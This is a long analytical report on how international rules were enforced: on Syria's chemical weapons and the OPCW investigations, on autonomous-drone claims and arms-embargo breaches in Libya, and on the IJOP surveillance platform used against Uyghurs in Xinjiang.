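Inspectors cannot prove that a declaration is complete, however many empty warehouses they visit, although a single undeclared barrel would show that it is false. Syria said that it had destroyed many of the relevant documents, so the main source was its own scientists, who answered to the government that had made the declaration. The convention also provides a stronger tool, the challenge inspection, which lets any member demand a search of any site in another member state at short notice. No member used it against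 Syria. A failed search would have embarrassed the member that requested it, and Syrian troops would still have controlled the road to the site.

Chlorine exposed another gap in the rules. Waterworks and factories everywhere use it, so members need not declare stocks held for peaceful purposes, and it counts as a chemical weapon only when someone intends to harm people with it. Helicopters began dropping barrels and cylinders of chlorine on opposition-held towns in the spring of 2014, while the ships were still collecting the declared stockpile. Sarin was used again in April 2017, killing more than 80 people in the northern town of Khan Shaykhun.

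### Naming the attackers

The OPCW sent a fact-finding mission to Syria in 2014, but the mission could only establish whether someone had used a toxic chemical. In August 2015 the Security Council, with Russia's vote, created a Joint Investigative Mechanism of the UN and the OPCW to identify those responsible. By the end of 2016 the mechanism had blamed Syrian government forces for three chlorine attacks and the Islamic State for one attack with mustard gas.

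In October 2017 the joint investigators blamed the Syrian government for Khan Shaykhun as well. The crater looked like one made by a bomb dropped from an aircraft, and Syrian military aircraft had been close to the town at the time. Investigators also had a reference sample from the removal operation, the sarin precursor that Syria had surrendered in 2014. Laboratories found the same unusual impurities in the precursor and in the sarin from Khan Shaykhun, which tied the sarin to the government's own production process.

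Russia objected that the investigators had never gone to Khan Shaykhun and had used samples handled by the opposition. It also pointed to hospital records, some of which showed victims admitted before the attack. The joint team had itself reported this anomaly in 57 cases, and had not determined whether staging or bad record-keeping in an emergency was the cause. This was a real weakness, but it does not explain the chemical match, since anyone staging the attack would have needed sarin made from the government's precursor or by its method.

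Russia vetoed an extension of the investigators' mandate two days before they delivered that report, arguing that the Council should read it first. It vetoed two more proposals in November 2017, one of them for an extension of only thirty days, and the investigation closed. Russia had helped to create the investigation, but the Council had set it up for a fixed term, so Russia could end it alone by vetoing any extension.

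OPCW members moved the job of identifying attackers in Syria to The Hague, where no country has a veto. In June 2018 a special session of their conference voted 82 to 24 to let the organisation do this itself, and the organisation formed an Investigation and Identification Team. Russia called this an intrusion on the Security Council's powers. China's deputy UN ambassador made a similar complaint in June 2026, saying that some of the OPCW's accountability bodies had exceeded their mandates, according to Xinhua's *China calls for early resolution of Syrian chemical weapons issue* (2026).

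Supporters of the new team replied that the convention requires the conference to promote the treaty's purpose, and that the team is not a court. It looks for "reasonable grounds" to believe that someone carried out an attack, a lower standard than a criminal conviction requires, and it cannot punish anyone. Their answer seems fair, because a ban on using chemical weapons would deter few governments if inspectors could confirm an attack but were not allowed to name the attacker. But the objectors are right that the convention does not expressly create such a body.

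The team's first report, in April 2020, concerned three attacks on the town of Ltamenah in March 2017. The team found reasonable grounds to believe that the Syrian air force had used sarin twice and dropped chlorine on the town's hospital, as Abdulghany recounts in *The Restoration of Syria’s Institutional Rights*. In later reports, it blamed the air force for chlorine attacks on Saraqib and Douma in 2018, and the Islamic State for a mustard attack in 2015.

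The Douma investigation drew the most serious criticism. In an assessment leaked in 2019, an OPCW engineer judged that two gas cylinders found there were more likely to have been placed by hand than dropped from aircraft. Russia and Syria took this as evidence that rebels had staged the attack. The OPCW's leadership replied that the engineer had not seen all the evidence, much of which came in after he stopped working on the case. The identification team commissioned new calculations from outside experts, considered whether the attack had been staged, and concluded in 2023 that at least one helicopter had dropped the cylinders, killing 43 people. The team's reasoning is detailed and fairly persuasive, but the OPCW damaged its credibility by handling an internal disagreement so secretively.

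### The loss of voting rights

After the Ltamenah report, the executive council gave Syria 90 days to declare the facilities behind those attacks, declare all its remaining chemical weapons and settle the open questions about its first declaration. Syria did none of these things. Both Syria and Russia denied that Syria had used chemical weapons, according to L'Orient Today's *Syria regains its voting rights at chemical weapons watchdog*.

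In April 2021 the conference voted 87 to 15, with 34 abstentions, to suspend Syria's right to vote, to stand for election to the executive council and to hold any office in the organisation. The OPCW had never done this to a member before, according to an Associated Press report in Newsday. Abdulghany points out that Syria remained a member with all its duties, and could still attend meetings and submit documents. The penalty did Assad little harm, and Syria kept refusing a visa to the lead expert on the declaration, which blocked talks between Syria and the OPCW for years.

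Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, only member states can ask the OPCW to act. Survivors of a gas attack may give it evidence but cannot lodge a complaint or appeal against its decisions. Syria had not joined the International Criminal Court, and Russia and China vetoed an attempt to refer the war to it in 2014, so survivors turned to European courts. French judges issued a warrant for Assad over Ghouta in 2023. France's highest court annulled it in July 2025 because he was head of state when it was issued. Judges then issued a new warrant because he was no longer in office.

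### After Assad

Ahmed al-Sharaa, a former insurgent commander, took power by force in December 2024, leading the offensive that drove out Assad. In October 2025, local electoral colleges, not the public, voted for a new parliament, and al-Sharaa was to appoint a third of its members. The Chemical Weapons Convention binds Syria whichever government runs it, so the OPCW did not need to judge his right to rule.

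Israel bombed known chemical weapons stores within days of Assad's fall without waiting for inspectors, and its foreign minister, Gideon Saar, said the aim was to keep the weapons from "the hands of radicals", as Flatoff reports. The strikes may have removed some weapons, but they also risked destroying evidence of what Assad had kept.

Al-Sharaa's government let the inspectors in. The OPCW's director-general visited Damascus in February 2025, teams began work in March, and from October the OPCW kept a continuous presence there. Besides the 26 declared locations, it had information about more than 100 others that might have been involved in the programme. By May 2026 its teams had visited more than 20 locations, interviewed former weapons specialists and found traces of chemical warfare agents in buried barrels. The OPCW reported that officials had also given them dozens of boxes of documents.

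In May 2026 inspectors found dozens of undeclared bombs and rockets. Some bombs were of the type used at Ltamenah and Khan Shaykhun, and some rockets were of the type used at Ghouta, according to the United Nations' *UN / SYRIA CHEMICAL WEAPONS*. Syria amended its declaration in June. By September it had also reported another production facility, two storage sites and a chemical for making nerve agents, none of which it had declared before, according to The Algemeiner's *Syria Begins Destroying Assad-Era Chemical Weapons* (2026).

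In June, Russia's delegate told the Security Council that the OPCW was rushing to assign blame and had long ago compromised itself, according to the United Nations' *‘Momentous Discovery’ Marks ‘Major Leap Forward’ in Accountability for Syria’s Chemical Weapons*. The new government has an obvious interest in incriminating the old one, so samples and documents should be handled carefully. But the finds match what inspectors suspected for a decade, when Assad still controlled the sites and had strong reasons to hide weapons there.

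The executive council restored Syria's rights on 9 July 2026. The 2021 decision required Syria to complete all the measures demanded of it first, and it had not. The conference had avoided this requirement in November 2025 through the OPCW's *Reinstatement of the Rights and Privileges of the Syrian Arab Republic* (2025), which let the council decide in light of "any progress made" and declared that the decision set no precedent. Nineteen of the 26 old problems were still open ten days before the vote, according to Abdulghany. The member states were rewarding cooperation rather than compliance, which was probably sensible because the new government had inherited the violations and the inspectors needed its help, but it made the rules look negotiable.

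Destruction resumed in August, when inspectors confirmed that Syria had destroyed 42 aerial bombs. In November the OPCW's new director-general, Sabrina Dallafior, told member states that these were the first declared chemical weapons whose destruction in Syria the organization had verified since 2014, according to *OPCW commends Syria's cooperation in destroying chemical weapons from ousted regime* (Ibrahim, 2026), a report by Syria's state news agency. Early that month, her staff also identified what they believe is more equipment for making or using chemical weapons.

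The work is still fragile. The OPCW pulled its staff out in March 2026 because of the regional war and sent them back weeks later. Syria says repeated Israeli attacks have hindered searches and endangered its teams. The new authorities also have trouble guarding what they find. In January, inspectors learned that 75 undeclared cylinders had disappeared from a site near Aleppo, and the Syrian army opened an investigation.

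Victims have gained more from the change of government than from the treaty. The UK government's *The United Kingdom remains steadfast in our commitment to the complete elimination* (2026) reports that Syria has arrested alleged perpetrators of the Ghouta attack. CNA's *Syria begins destroying Assad-era chemical weapons* (2026) reports that in September Syria was preparing the first court hearing for suspects linked to the programme. Assad, however, is in Russia. Dallafior met survivors and bereaved families near Damascus in October.

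### Why it worked as far as it did

A threat of force almost certainly brought Syria into the Chemical Weapons Convention. Syria had stayed out for sixteen years, then joined within a month of the Ghouta attack, when American ships were in position to strike. Later uses of force achieved much less. The United States bombed Syrian targets after the attacks on Khan Shaykhun in 2017 and Douma in 2018, but Syria still did not make an honest declaration of its chemical weapons. In 2013 Assad could avoid being bombed by taking a specific step that inspectors could confirm. The later strikes were punishment for what he had already done, and the United States offered him no similar deal.

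Agreement between the United States and Russia mattered at least as much. Russia was Assad's main protector and could press him in ways that Washington could not, and its vote made Resolution 2118 possible. But the agreement covered only the removal of the declared weapons. It gave Russia a way to prevent an American attack on its ally, and once the chemicals had been shipped out of Syria, Russia had little more to gain from exposing Assad. By 2017 it was fighting on his side and vetoing the investigation.

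The materials also suited inspection. Making sarin on Syria's scale took hundreds of tonnes of precursors, special reactors and filling machines, all of which people could count, seal and destroy. Removing these probably reduced how much sarin Assad's forces could use later, although nobody can measure by how much. This method was almost useless against chlorine, and it could not remove Syrian chemists' knowledge.

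The OPCW had trained inspectors, approved laboratories and sixteen years of experience with other countries' stockpiles, so its first team could reach Damascus four days after the council's decision. A new agency would have needed months to hire people. Member states gave more than €48 million for the destruction in 2013 and 2014, and have since given or pledged €64.3 million for later missions, according to the OPCW. Several governments also supplied ships and plants.

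These advantages did not make up for a hostile government. From 2014 to 2024 the inspectors had the same treaty and resolution as they have now, and largely the same list of questions, but they could not find the hidden bombs. They found them about fourteen months after they started work under a government that opened the sites. Even that government may never be able to give a full account. Flatoff reports that Mohamad Katoub, its ambassador to the OPCW, told Arms Control Today that he did not expect a completely accurate declaration.

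## Autonomous drones in Libya and the UN arms embargo

Libya's civil war of 2019 and 2020 depended on weapons that foreign governments sent in despite the arms embargo the UN Security Council had imposed in 2011. One of them was the Kargu-2, a small Turkish attack drone that became famous in 2021 as perhaps the first machine to hunt people without a human operator. The evidence that it did so is weak, but there is much better evidence that Turkey broke the embargo by sending it.

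### Two rival authorities

A UN-brokered agreement in December 2015 created the Government of National Accord in Tripoli, which the Security Council recognised as Libya's only legitimate government. The House of Representatives, a parliament elected on a low turnout in 2014, sat in the east and never approved that government's cabinet. The House backed Khalifa Haftar, a former officer in Gaddafi's army whose forces controlled most of the east. Haftar attacked Tripoli on 4 April 2019. He said he was freeing the capital from militias and terrorists, while the government there called the attack an attempted coup.

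Libyans had no practical way to remove either authority. According to the UN's *Final report of the Panel of Experts on Libya* (2021), armed groups had infiltrated state institutions in Tripoli. In Benghazi, Haftar's main city, attackers shot the lawyer Hanan al-Baraasi dead in a busy street a day after she posted videos accusing his army of corruption.

Both sides depended on foreign help, which came from the United Arab Emirates, Russia, Egypt and Jordan for Haftar and from Turkey for the Tripoli government. At the end of 2019 Haftar controlled the roads into the capital and most of the airspace. Turkey had signed a military agreement with the Tripoli government that November, and it then sent frigates, air defence missiles, advisers, artillery and drones. The government's forces went on the offensive in March 2020 and had pushed Haftar's troops away from Tripoli by early June.

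### How the Kargu-2 works

The Kargu-2, made by the Turkish state-owned company STM, is a four-rotor drone that carries an explosive charge and destroys itself when it attacks. Such weapons are called loitering munitions because they can wait over an area until a target appears. Army Recognition's *Expodefensa 2017 Kargu 2 multi-rotor attack UAV launched by STM* (2017) gives the drone's weight as 6.2 kilograms, its range as 5 kilometres and its flight time as 10 minutes. One soldier can carry and launch it, but its short range means the crew has to stay fairly close to the enemy.

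In an ordinary attack, the drone flies itself to an area, and an operator at a portable control station picks a target and orders the strike. The drone then dives and explodes close to the target. Software could take over any of these steps. It could steer the drone to a place, follow a vehicle the operator has picked, or pick the target itself by sorting objects in the camera image into categories such as "vehicle" and "person". People call all these functions autonomous, but the operator loses the decision about whom to attack only when software picks the target.

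STM's own descriptions of the Kargu differ. sUAS News' *KARGU Rotary Wing Attack Drone* (2020), published before the panel's report, describes autonomous and manual modes and onboard machine learning software for use against static or moving targets. STM's undated brochure *Tactical Mini UAV Systems* claims full autonomy only for navigation and says the operator has full control of the strike. Al-Monitor's *Turkish drone sets off international buzz over 'killer robots'* (2021) reports that in autonomous mode the drone can attack without a data link to its operator.

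### What the panel wrote, and what it did not establish

The panel discussed the Kargu-2 in two paragraphs on how foreign weapons had changed the war. It wrote that, after the government's offensive began, drones "or the lethal autonomous weapons systems such as the STM Kargu-2" had "hunted down and remotely engaged" supply convoys and retreating soldiers. It said the autonomous weapons "were programmed to attack targets without requiring data connectivity" with an operator, and called this "a true 'fire, forget and find' capability".

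The first statement uses "or", so it would be true even if remotely piloted drones had made every attack. The second describes how the weapons were set up but leaves open what they did in flight. A drone that merely follows a target its operator has already chosen would also need no data link, though the word "find" suggests that the panel meant more than that. The panel also gave no date or place for any Kargu-2 attack. News reports gave the date as March 2020 because Tripoli announced its offensive on 27 March, but the panel's list of embargo breaches says the panel identified the drone in Libya on 27 May.

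The panel supported its whole account of the fighting with a single note, which cites confidential military sources, UN reporting, two published analyses, the panel's own work and social media commentary. It did not link any of these sources to the claim about autonomy or report that a Kargu-2 had killed anyone. Its phrase "significant casualties" refers to Haftar's Pantsir air defence systems, but an article in The Verge, reprinted in Rešlová's *Libya, The Use of Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems*, took it to mean his soldiers.

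The story reached the press in May 2021. Axios' *The age of killer robots may have already begun* (2021) opened by saying that a drone able to choose its own targets had attacked soldiers, then noted that it was unclear whether any had died. Zachary Kallenborn, a drone warfare researcher and one of the first to write about the passage, thought it "heavily implies" the use of machine learning. But George Mason University's *Autonomous weapons aren’t science fiction* (2021) reports that he also said nobody knew whether anyone had used the drone autonomously against people, only that it could be used that way. Jack McDonald of King's College London was more sceptical. He pointed out that long-range missiles and howitzers were used in the same battle, so it would be hard to attribute casualties to any one weapon.

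Turkish officials and STM denied the autonomous attacks but not the drone's presence. Anonymous military sources told Al-Monitor that Turkish-backed forces had used Kargu-2s in Libya several times, but that the drones flew autonomously only as far as the target area, where operators decided on each strike. According to the EurAsian Times, STM's chief executive, Özgür Güleryüz, said an operator had to press a button for the drone to attack. İsmail Demir, who ran the Turkish government's arms procurement agency, said in TurDef's *Demir Denies UN Report* that Turkey could field the capability for autonomous attacks but only attacked targets it had identified with complete certainty.

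All of these people had an interest in denying the claim, and no army meets Demir's standard of certainty. Still, their account is compatible with most of what the panel wrote. Kallenborn observed that a Kargu-2 attacking autonomously looks exactly like one under manual control. An explosion also leaves little trace of which mode the operator had selected, whereas chemists could trace the sarin in Syria to the government's stockpile by its impurities. Better evidence would have to come from the control stations or the drones' software, which the users and the maker held.

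The focus on the Kargu-2 also drew attention away from an older weapon. The panel's list of weapons that reached the Tripoli government's forces includes an Israeli-made Harpy, which dates from the 1980s. The Harpy circles over an area for up to nine hours, looks for signals from air defence radars and dives on any it finds. No person chooses the particular radar. If that counts as an autonomous weapon, such weapons existed decades before the war in Libya. The Kargu-2's new feature would have been software that recognises people, who are far easier to confuse with something else than military radars are.

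### How the embargo was supposed to work

The Security Council had banned weapons of every type, so the embargo applied whether or not the Kargu-2 was autonomous. The panel listed the drone among Turkey's breaches, alongside howitzers and armoured vehicles. A regulator enforcing a general ban does not have to decide which weapons are autonomous.

The ban came from Resolution 1970, which the Council adopted in February 2011 under Chapter VII of the UN Charter, so it bound every member state. States had to stop arms from reaching Libya, directly or indirectly, and arms could not leave Libya either. Several bodies handled enforcement. A sanctions committee of all fifteen Council members could approve exceptions. It also decided which people faced travel bans and which people and companies faced asset freezes, usually after a member state proposed them. It worked by consensus, so any member could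 block a decision.

The six-member Panel of Experts investigated for the committee. It collected photographs, satellite images, flight data and shipping papers, asked governments for explanations, and published its findings. It could not search ships, compel answers or impose penalties. From 2016 the Council also allowed navies to inspect suspicious ships on the high seas off Libya, provided they first tried to get the consent of the state where the ship was registered. The European Union took on this task, but its first operation, Sophia, did not have enough ships for physical inspections. Operation Irini replaced it on 1 April 2020, days after Tripoli's offensive began.

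### Why the panel called it "totally ineffective"

Turkey and the Emirates were supposed to enforce the arms embargo but were breaking it. The UN panel wrote that they controlled their entire supply chains, which made deliveries hard to detect and harder to stop. Private smugglers depend on governments for ports, insurance and export papers, and any of those governments may catch them, whereas Turkey and the Emirates could use their own aircraft and escort their own cargoes.

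In January 2020 the Lebanese-flagged ship *Bana* loaded tanks, rocket launchers and boxes marked as explosive at the Turkish port of Mersin, according to crew members who later testified in Italy. Its declared destination was Tunisia, but it sailed to Tripoli with its tracking signal off, ten Turkish soldiers on board and two Turkish frigates as escorts. Crews on other ships hid the decks behind rows of containers or stopped unloading during the roughly 90 minutes a day when commercial satellites could photograph the port.

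Haftar's suppliers relied more on aircraft. The panel counted at least 505 Russian military cargo flights from Syria to eastern Libya in 2020, which could have carried about 23,000 tonnes if every aircraft was full. Russia also sent at least nine MiG-29 fighters and four Su-24 bombers, which contractors from the Russian company Wagner operated. The Emirates sent armoured vehicles and Mirage jets, and Jordan trained Haftar's soldiers. After government forces captured a Pantsir air defence system, the United States broke the embargo by flying it out of Libya so that specialists could study it.

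On 10 June 2020, Irini's naval patrols tried three times to inspect the *Cirkin*, a cargo ship that had delivered tanks and missiles two weeks earlier. Three Turkish frigates blocked them, claiming the ship was under their protection, and the *Cirkin* unloaded in secret at Misrata the next day. Three months later a German frigate boarded the *Royal Diamond 7*, a tanker taking jet fuel to Benghazi, and Greek authorities seized the cargo. Tripoli and Turkey complained that sea patrols hurt them more than they hurt Haftar, whose supplies came mainly by air and overland from Egypt. Irini had acted against both sides, but the complaint about the routes was fair.

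Nobody boarded the aircraft, although the Council had urged all states to inspect Libya-bound cargo in their own territory if they had reasonable grounds for suspicion. The panel found that Egypt, Jordan, Syria, Turkey and the Emirates had all failed to inspect such cargo, even after it wrote to them with details. Jordan, Turkey and the Emirates also either didn't answer the panel's questions or gave little information.

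Governments enforced the embargo better against private companies. In 2019 a group of mercenaries planned to buy surplus military helicopters for Haftar at an auction in Jordan. Jordanian authorities learned of the plan and suspended the auction, so the group hurriedly bought other aircraft. Haftar disliked the replacements and threatened the group's managers, so twenty of the men fled to Malta by boat. Italy seized the *Bana* when it reached Genoa and arrested its captain. Kazakhstan suspended or revoked the licences of three cargo airlines, after which the Emirates had to fly supplies in their own military transports. In September 2020 the EU froze the assets of companies behind the *Bana* and the *Cirkin*, and those of one of the Kazakh airlines.

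These measures made the embargo harder to break and sometimes delayed a delivery, but they could not stop a state that was willing to use its own air force or navy. The Council did not punish any of the governments that the panel named, and Russia could have vetoed any attempt. STM did not obviously suffer either. An unnamed European member of NATO has since ordered the Kargu, according to Yaylali's *STM secures first European export of Kargu and Alpagu loitering munitions*.

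A ceasefire in October 2020 stopped the large battles, but later panel reports, including one from December 2024, recorded further embargo breaches by suppliers of both sides. In January 2025 the Council relaxed the embargo to let states train Libyan forces if the sole purpose was to reunite the country's divided military. This legalized some of what states were already doing and gave them a reason to describe other training as serving that purpose.

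### Why recognition did not protect Turkey

Turkey argued that it was helping the UN-recognised government at that government's request. A recognised government can normally invite foreign troops and buy weapons abroad, but the embargo covered all of Libya. Under Article 103 of the UN Charter, members' Charter obligations override their obligations under other treaties, so the military agreement of November 2019 could not authorise what the Security Council had forbidden.

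The embargo had narrow exceptions for the Tripoli government. Suppliers could give it non-lethal equipment and certain security assistance. The panel accepted two contracts under these exceptions, both for advice on the long-term organisation of the government's security forces, but rejected the same defence for Turkey's combat training. Since 2014, anyone sending the government weapons had needed the sanctions committee's approval in advance. Turkey would have needed approval from a committee that included Russia, which was helping Haftar.

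Some states, which had often sent military forces with Tripoli's approval, relied instead on Resolution 2214 of 2015, in which the Council urged members to fight terrorism in Libya "by all means". The panel replied that the embargo took precedence because it was binding, whereas the later resolution only urged states to act and told them to follow the Charter.

The panel's legal reasoning is convincing, but the result was unfair to Tripoli. A government under attack by forces with illegal foreign weapons could not lawfully get comparable weapons to defend itself unless every committee member agreed. Foreign military power did more than the embargo to limit the fighting. Turkey's intervention broke the siege but also drew in Russian fighter jets, and by the summer of 2020 the two sides had reached a new stand-off in central Libya.

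### The law that applied to the users

The law of armed conflict applied to whoever launched a Kargu-2, because in a civil war it covers rebels as well as governments. Attackers must distinguish fighters from civilians, do everything feasible to check their targets, and spare anyone who is surrendering or too badly wounded to fight. Soldiers who are retreating but have not surrendered remain lawful targets.

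*The Kargu-2 Autonomous Attack Drone* (2021), written by the lawyer Hitoshi Nasu for the Lieber Institute, applied these rules to the drone. Nasu argued that the debate over whether a robot had killed for the first time focused on the wrong question. A commander could meet the duty to protect civilians by sending the drone only where none were likely to be, even if nobody supervised it in flight. It was harder to protect soldiers who were unconscious or trying to surrender, because the camera might not recognise that they were. If a commander used the drone knowing that it could not spare such people, that might amount to an unlawful order to take no prisoners.

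An attack can be unlawful even when a human controls the weapon. In January 2020 a missile killed about 30 cadets on the parade square of Tripoli's military academy. Government engineers concluded from the fragments that a drone had fired a Chinese-made guided missile. Nobody has suggested that the drone chose its own target, but the panel found that the attack had almost certainly broken the law because the cadets were not taking part in the fighting.

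Nasu concluded that existing law leaves no gap in accountability, since commanders answer for every weapon they use. This seems right in principle, but a prosecutor would have to know what the commander understood about the software and how the crew had set it, which the UN's investigators could not establish. The International Criminal Court can prosecute war crimes committed in Libya because Resolution 1970 also referred the country to it. Survivors can send the court evidence but cannot make it bring a case, and the embargo gave them no body to complain to.

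### Negotiations on autonomous weapons

The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes the law of armed conflict, thinks the existing rules are not enough. It objects that the user of an autonomous weapon does not choose the specific target or the exact time and place of the strike, although the law expects people to make those judgments. In August 2021 it proposed banning autonomous weapons whose effects nobody can adequately predict and any that target people. It would allow others under human supervision, with limits on their targets, location and duration of use. An autonomous Kargu-2 attack on soldiers would fall under the ban on targeting people even if every victim was a lawful target, while a Harpy aimed at a radar might remain legal.

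Nasu doubted that a treaty would help. He wrote that artillery shells already kill people the gunner can't see, and that a drone that picks out fighters might harm fewer civilians. He also thought that states keep weapons treaties only when they share an interest in doing so and the weapon's drawbacks outweigh its usefulness to them. The comparison with artillery depends on the drone's recognition software working reliably, and nobody has published data on how the Kargu-2 performed in Libya.

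States have discussed autonomous weapons since 2014 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty whose protocols restrict weapons such as landmines and blinding lasers. In 2019 they endorsed eleven non-binding principles, including that the law of armed conflict applies fully to autonomous weapons and that people remain responsible for using them. In December 2024 the UN General Assembly voted 166 to 3 for further talks, with Russia, Belarus and North Korea against. Such votes carry political weight but are not binding. Under the convention, states decide by consensus, so a single objection can prevent negotiations on a binding protocol.

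The convention's review conference opened in Geneva on 16 November 2026. A dispute over observers' rights held up the first day (Arete News, *Russia stalls talks as countries push for autonomous weapons treaty*, 2026). By the middle of the conference, 98 states supported a binding instrument, according to the campaign group Stop Killer Robots (*98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*). But the 128 parties failed to agree on a mandate to negotiate one (Ziegler, *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus*, 2026). JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) attributes the failure to opposition from the United States and Russia.

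Supporters could still write a treaty outside the convention, as other governments did with landmines in 1997 when talks under it produced too little. The landmine treaty binds more than 150 states and has made the weapon much less acceptable, but it does not bind states that never joined, such as Russia. In July 2020 the panel identified Russian-designed anti-personnel mines in positions that Russian contractors had left in Libya.

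## Surveillance of Uyghurs in Xinjiang and foreign export controls

The Chinese Communist Party has ruled China since 1949 and has undisputed control of Xinjiang, the north-western region where most of the country's Uyghurs live. The party directs the police and the courts. Its leaders in Beijing choose the regional party secretary, the most powerful official in Xinjiang, and residents cannot vote that person out. Xinjiang's government used foreign technology to watch people it already ruled, whereas Libya's rival authorities needed foreign weapons to hold territory.

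The Uyghurs are a mostly Muslim people of nearly 11 million who speak a Turkic language. In 2009 Uyghurs rioted in the regional capital, Urumqi, and killed nearly 200 people, most of them from China's Han majority. From 2013 Uyghur attackers killed dozens of civilians in several Chinese cities, according to ICIJ, an international network of investigative journalists. In late 2016 the government began detaining people in very large numbers. Human Rights Watch's *China's Algorithms of Repression*, published in 2019, cites credible estimates that the camps held up to a million people, in a region with 13 million Uyghurs and other Turkic Muslims.

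### How the police platform works

The Integrated Joint Operations Platform (IJOP) is a police system that gathers data on everyone in Xinjiang and sends officials the names of people to investigate. Human Rights Watch obtained a copy of the officials' phone app in early 2018 and had Cure53, a Berlin security company, reverse-engineer it. Because the researchers had no password and never connected to the central servers, they could see the app's instructions to officials but not how the central system selected people to investigate.

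Much of the data comes from machines. Cameras and checkpoints record people's movements, and "wifi sniffers" collect the identifying addresses of phones and computers. Drivers have to swipe an identity card to buy petrol. Gates at some checkpoints also copy identifying numbers from the phones of people walking through, without their knowledge. Officials enter the rest by hand, often during home visits that families apparently cannot refuse. The app prompts officials to enter a person's height to the centimetre, blood type, bank account, relatives and religious status, and whether the person uses any of 51 "suspicious" internet tools, including WhatsApp. The system links all of this to the person's national identity number.

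The platform then flags behaviour it treats as abnormal, such as using too much electricity, leaving a registered district without permission, staying abroad too long or refuelling a car registered to somebody else. Relatives also come under suspicion, including those of anyone who has taken out a new phone number. One woman living abroad told Human Rights Watch that her mother bought a SIM card with her son's identity card to call her. Police detained the mother and son two days later.

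Each alert becomes a task, called an investigative mission in the app. An official receives the person's details, questions them or their family, and picks an explanation from a menu. For high electricity use, the choices include renovation, new appliances and "no explanation", which counts as suspicious. The official then reports whether the police should look further. When a checkpoint detects someone the system is looking for, the code provides for collecting information, holding the person for interrogation or arresting them immediately. The app also scores officials on how well they complete their tasks. Officials have good reason to comply, because the campaign detains those it considers disloyal.

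Some administrators also gave residents a numerical risk score. Kang (2025) reports in the Associated Press investigation *Amazon, IBM, and Dell helped build China's surveillance state brick by brick* that they often scored people out of 100 and deducted points for growing a beard, being between 15 and 55 years old, or just being Uyghur. Human Rights Watch had found that most of the behaviour the app treated as a problem had nothing to do with ethnicity or religion. The two findings are compatible because a rule about electricity meters can apply to everybody while the score that helps decide who goes to a camp counts ethnicity against a person.

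Leaked police bulletins show how often an alert led to detention. Over about a week in June 2017, the platform listed 24,412 "suspicious" people in four parts of southern Xinjiang. According to The Irish Times' *China Cables*, police sent 15,683 of them to camps and detained another 706 on criminal grounds, together about two-thirds of the list. They put 2,096 under surveillance and recorded 5,508 whom they could not yet detain. Some of the people listed could not be found, and others had died but their identity cards were still being used by someone else. Human Rights Watch (2020) obtained a list of more than 2,000 detainees from Aksu prefecture and concluded that the platform had apparently flagged them before officials decided what to do with them.

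It is unclear how sophisticated the software is. James Mulvenon, an American intelligence contractor who checked the leaked bulletins for ICIJ, called the platform a "cybernetic brain" that replaces human judgment with AI. Human Rights Watch had better evidence, from code, and found mostly simple rules, such as "if the driver is not the registered owner, investigate". But the code covered only the app, and the group could not tell whether the central system was more sophisticated. The system was certainly unreliable. Engineers at Landasoft, a Shanghai company whose software helped to run the platform, once rushed to fix a bug so that police could release hundreds of people the system had labelled high-risk.

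Superiors nevertheless told officers that "computers cannot lie", according to Nureli Abliz, a former engineer for the Xinjiang government. One woman's boss thought her listing was a mistake until he looked her up on the platform, and then told her she would end up in a camp. *From Democracies to Autocracies* (Sania, Ziosi and Barez, 2026) compares the Xinjiang platform with five systems in other countries, including the United States and Britain. It identifies failures of human oversight like these as one of the features that help AI systems serve authoritarian ends, and finds such features in democracies too.

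### China's account and the UN assessment

The Chinese government says it is fighting terrorism in Xinjiang. In a March 2019 policy paper, it said authorities there had arrested nearly 13,000 terrorists since 2014. It describes the camps as vocational training centres, where trainees learn Mandarin, law and job skills and can go home regularly. The Chinese embassy in London said in 2019 that Xinjiang had gone three years without a terrorist incident. The government called the leaked documents "pure fabrication". The Xinjiang government told the Associated Press that it respects privacy and does not target any ethnic group. It also said that Western countries use the same kind of technology, and called the United States "a true surveillance state".

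The earlier violence was real, and attacks may have stopped, as the government says, but it controls news from Xinjiang too tightly for outsiders to check. Detaining hundreds of thousands of people would probably prevent some attacks even if nearly all the detainees were innocent. But that does not justify investigating people for often avoiding their front door, which the app flags as suspicious. Human Rights Watch concluded that many, if not most, of the behaviours the system looked for had no clear connection to terrorism.

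The UN human rights office, OHCHR (2022), found that China had committed serious human rights violations in Xinjiang. Two-thirds of the 26 former camp detainees it interviewed described treatment that would amount to torture or other ill-treatment. It found large-scale arbitrary detention at least between 2017 and 2019, which it said might amount to crimes against humanity. It was more cautious about surveillance, saying that the available documents "suggest key elements of a consistent pattern" of invasive electronic monitoring that the authorities directed at Uyghurs and other mainly Muslim groups.

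OHCHR asked China to make its surveillance lawful, necessary and proportionate, and asked surveillance companies to assess the risks of their products more thoroughly. It cannot compel China or the companies to comply. The Geneva Observer's *Note verbale on China's position on the OHCHR Assessment* (2022) records that China had firmly opposed the assessment's publication. In October 2022 the UN Human Rights Council, a body of 47 states, voted 19 to 17 against debating the assessment.

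### Why Chinese law did not restrain the police

China had no general law on privacy or personal data when the platform came into use, but the police were probably breaking other laws. Human Rights Watch points out that only investigators working on a specific criminal case could search a phone, and they had to show a warrant. Former residents described routine phone checks without warrants. Using WhatsApp was not a crime, and no law limited how long a person could stay abroad.

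OHCHR emphasises what the law allowed more than Human Rights Watch does. China's counter-terrorism rules let police use "technological investigative measures", keep biometric data and restrict suspects' movements. The regional rules define extremism so broadly that it includes some beards and veils. The two organisations differ on how much of the surveillance had a legal basis, but residents of Xinjiang had no independent court to settle the question. According to Human Rights Watch, the Ministry of Public Security, which runs the police, is accountable only to the party.

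China has since passed the Personal Information Protection Law, which took effect in November 2021. It covers state bodies as well as companies and bars them from collecting more data than their duties require. But the police do not need consent for data they need for their legal duties, and they do not have to inform people if doing so would interfere with those duties. If a state body breaks the rules, its superiors or the data protection authorities can order it to correct the problem. The law therefore restrains companies much more than it restrains police whose superiors ordered the surveillance.

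China's AI rules mostly do not address police surveillance. Its rules on recommendation algorithms (2022) and generative AI (2023) govern services offered to the public, so they do not cover a police database. Its rules on facial recognition, which the Ministry of Public Security helped to write and which took effect in June 2025, allow the equipment in public places where public security requires it.

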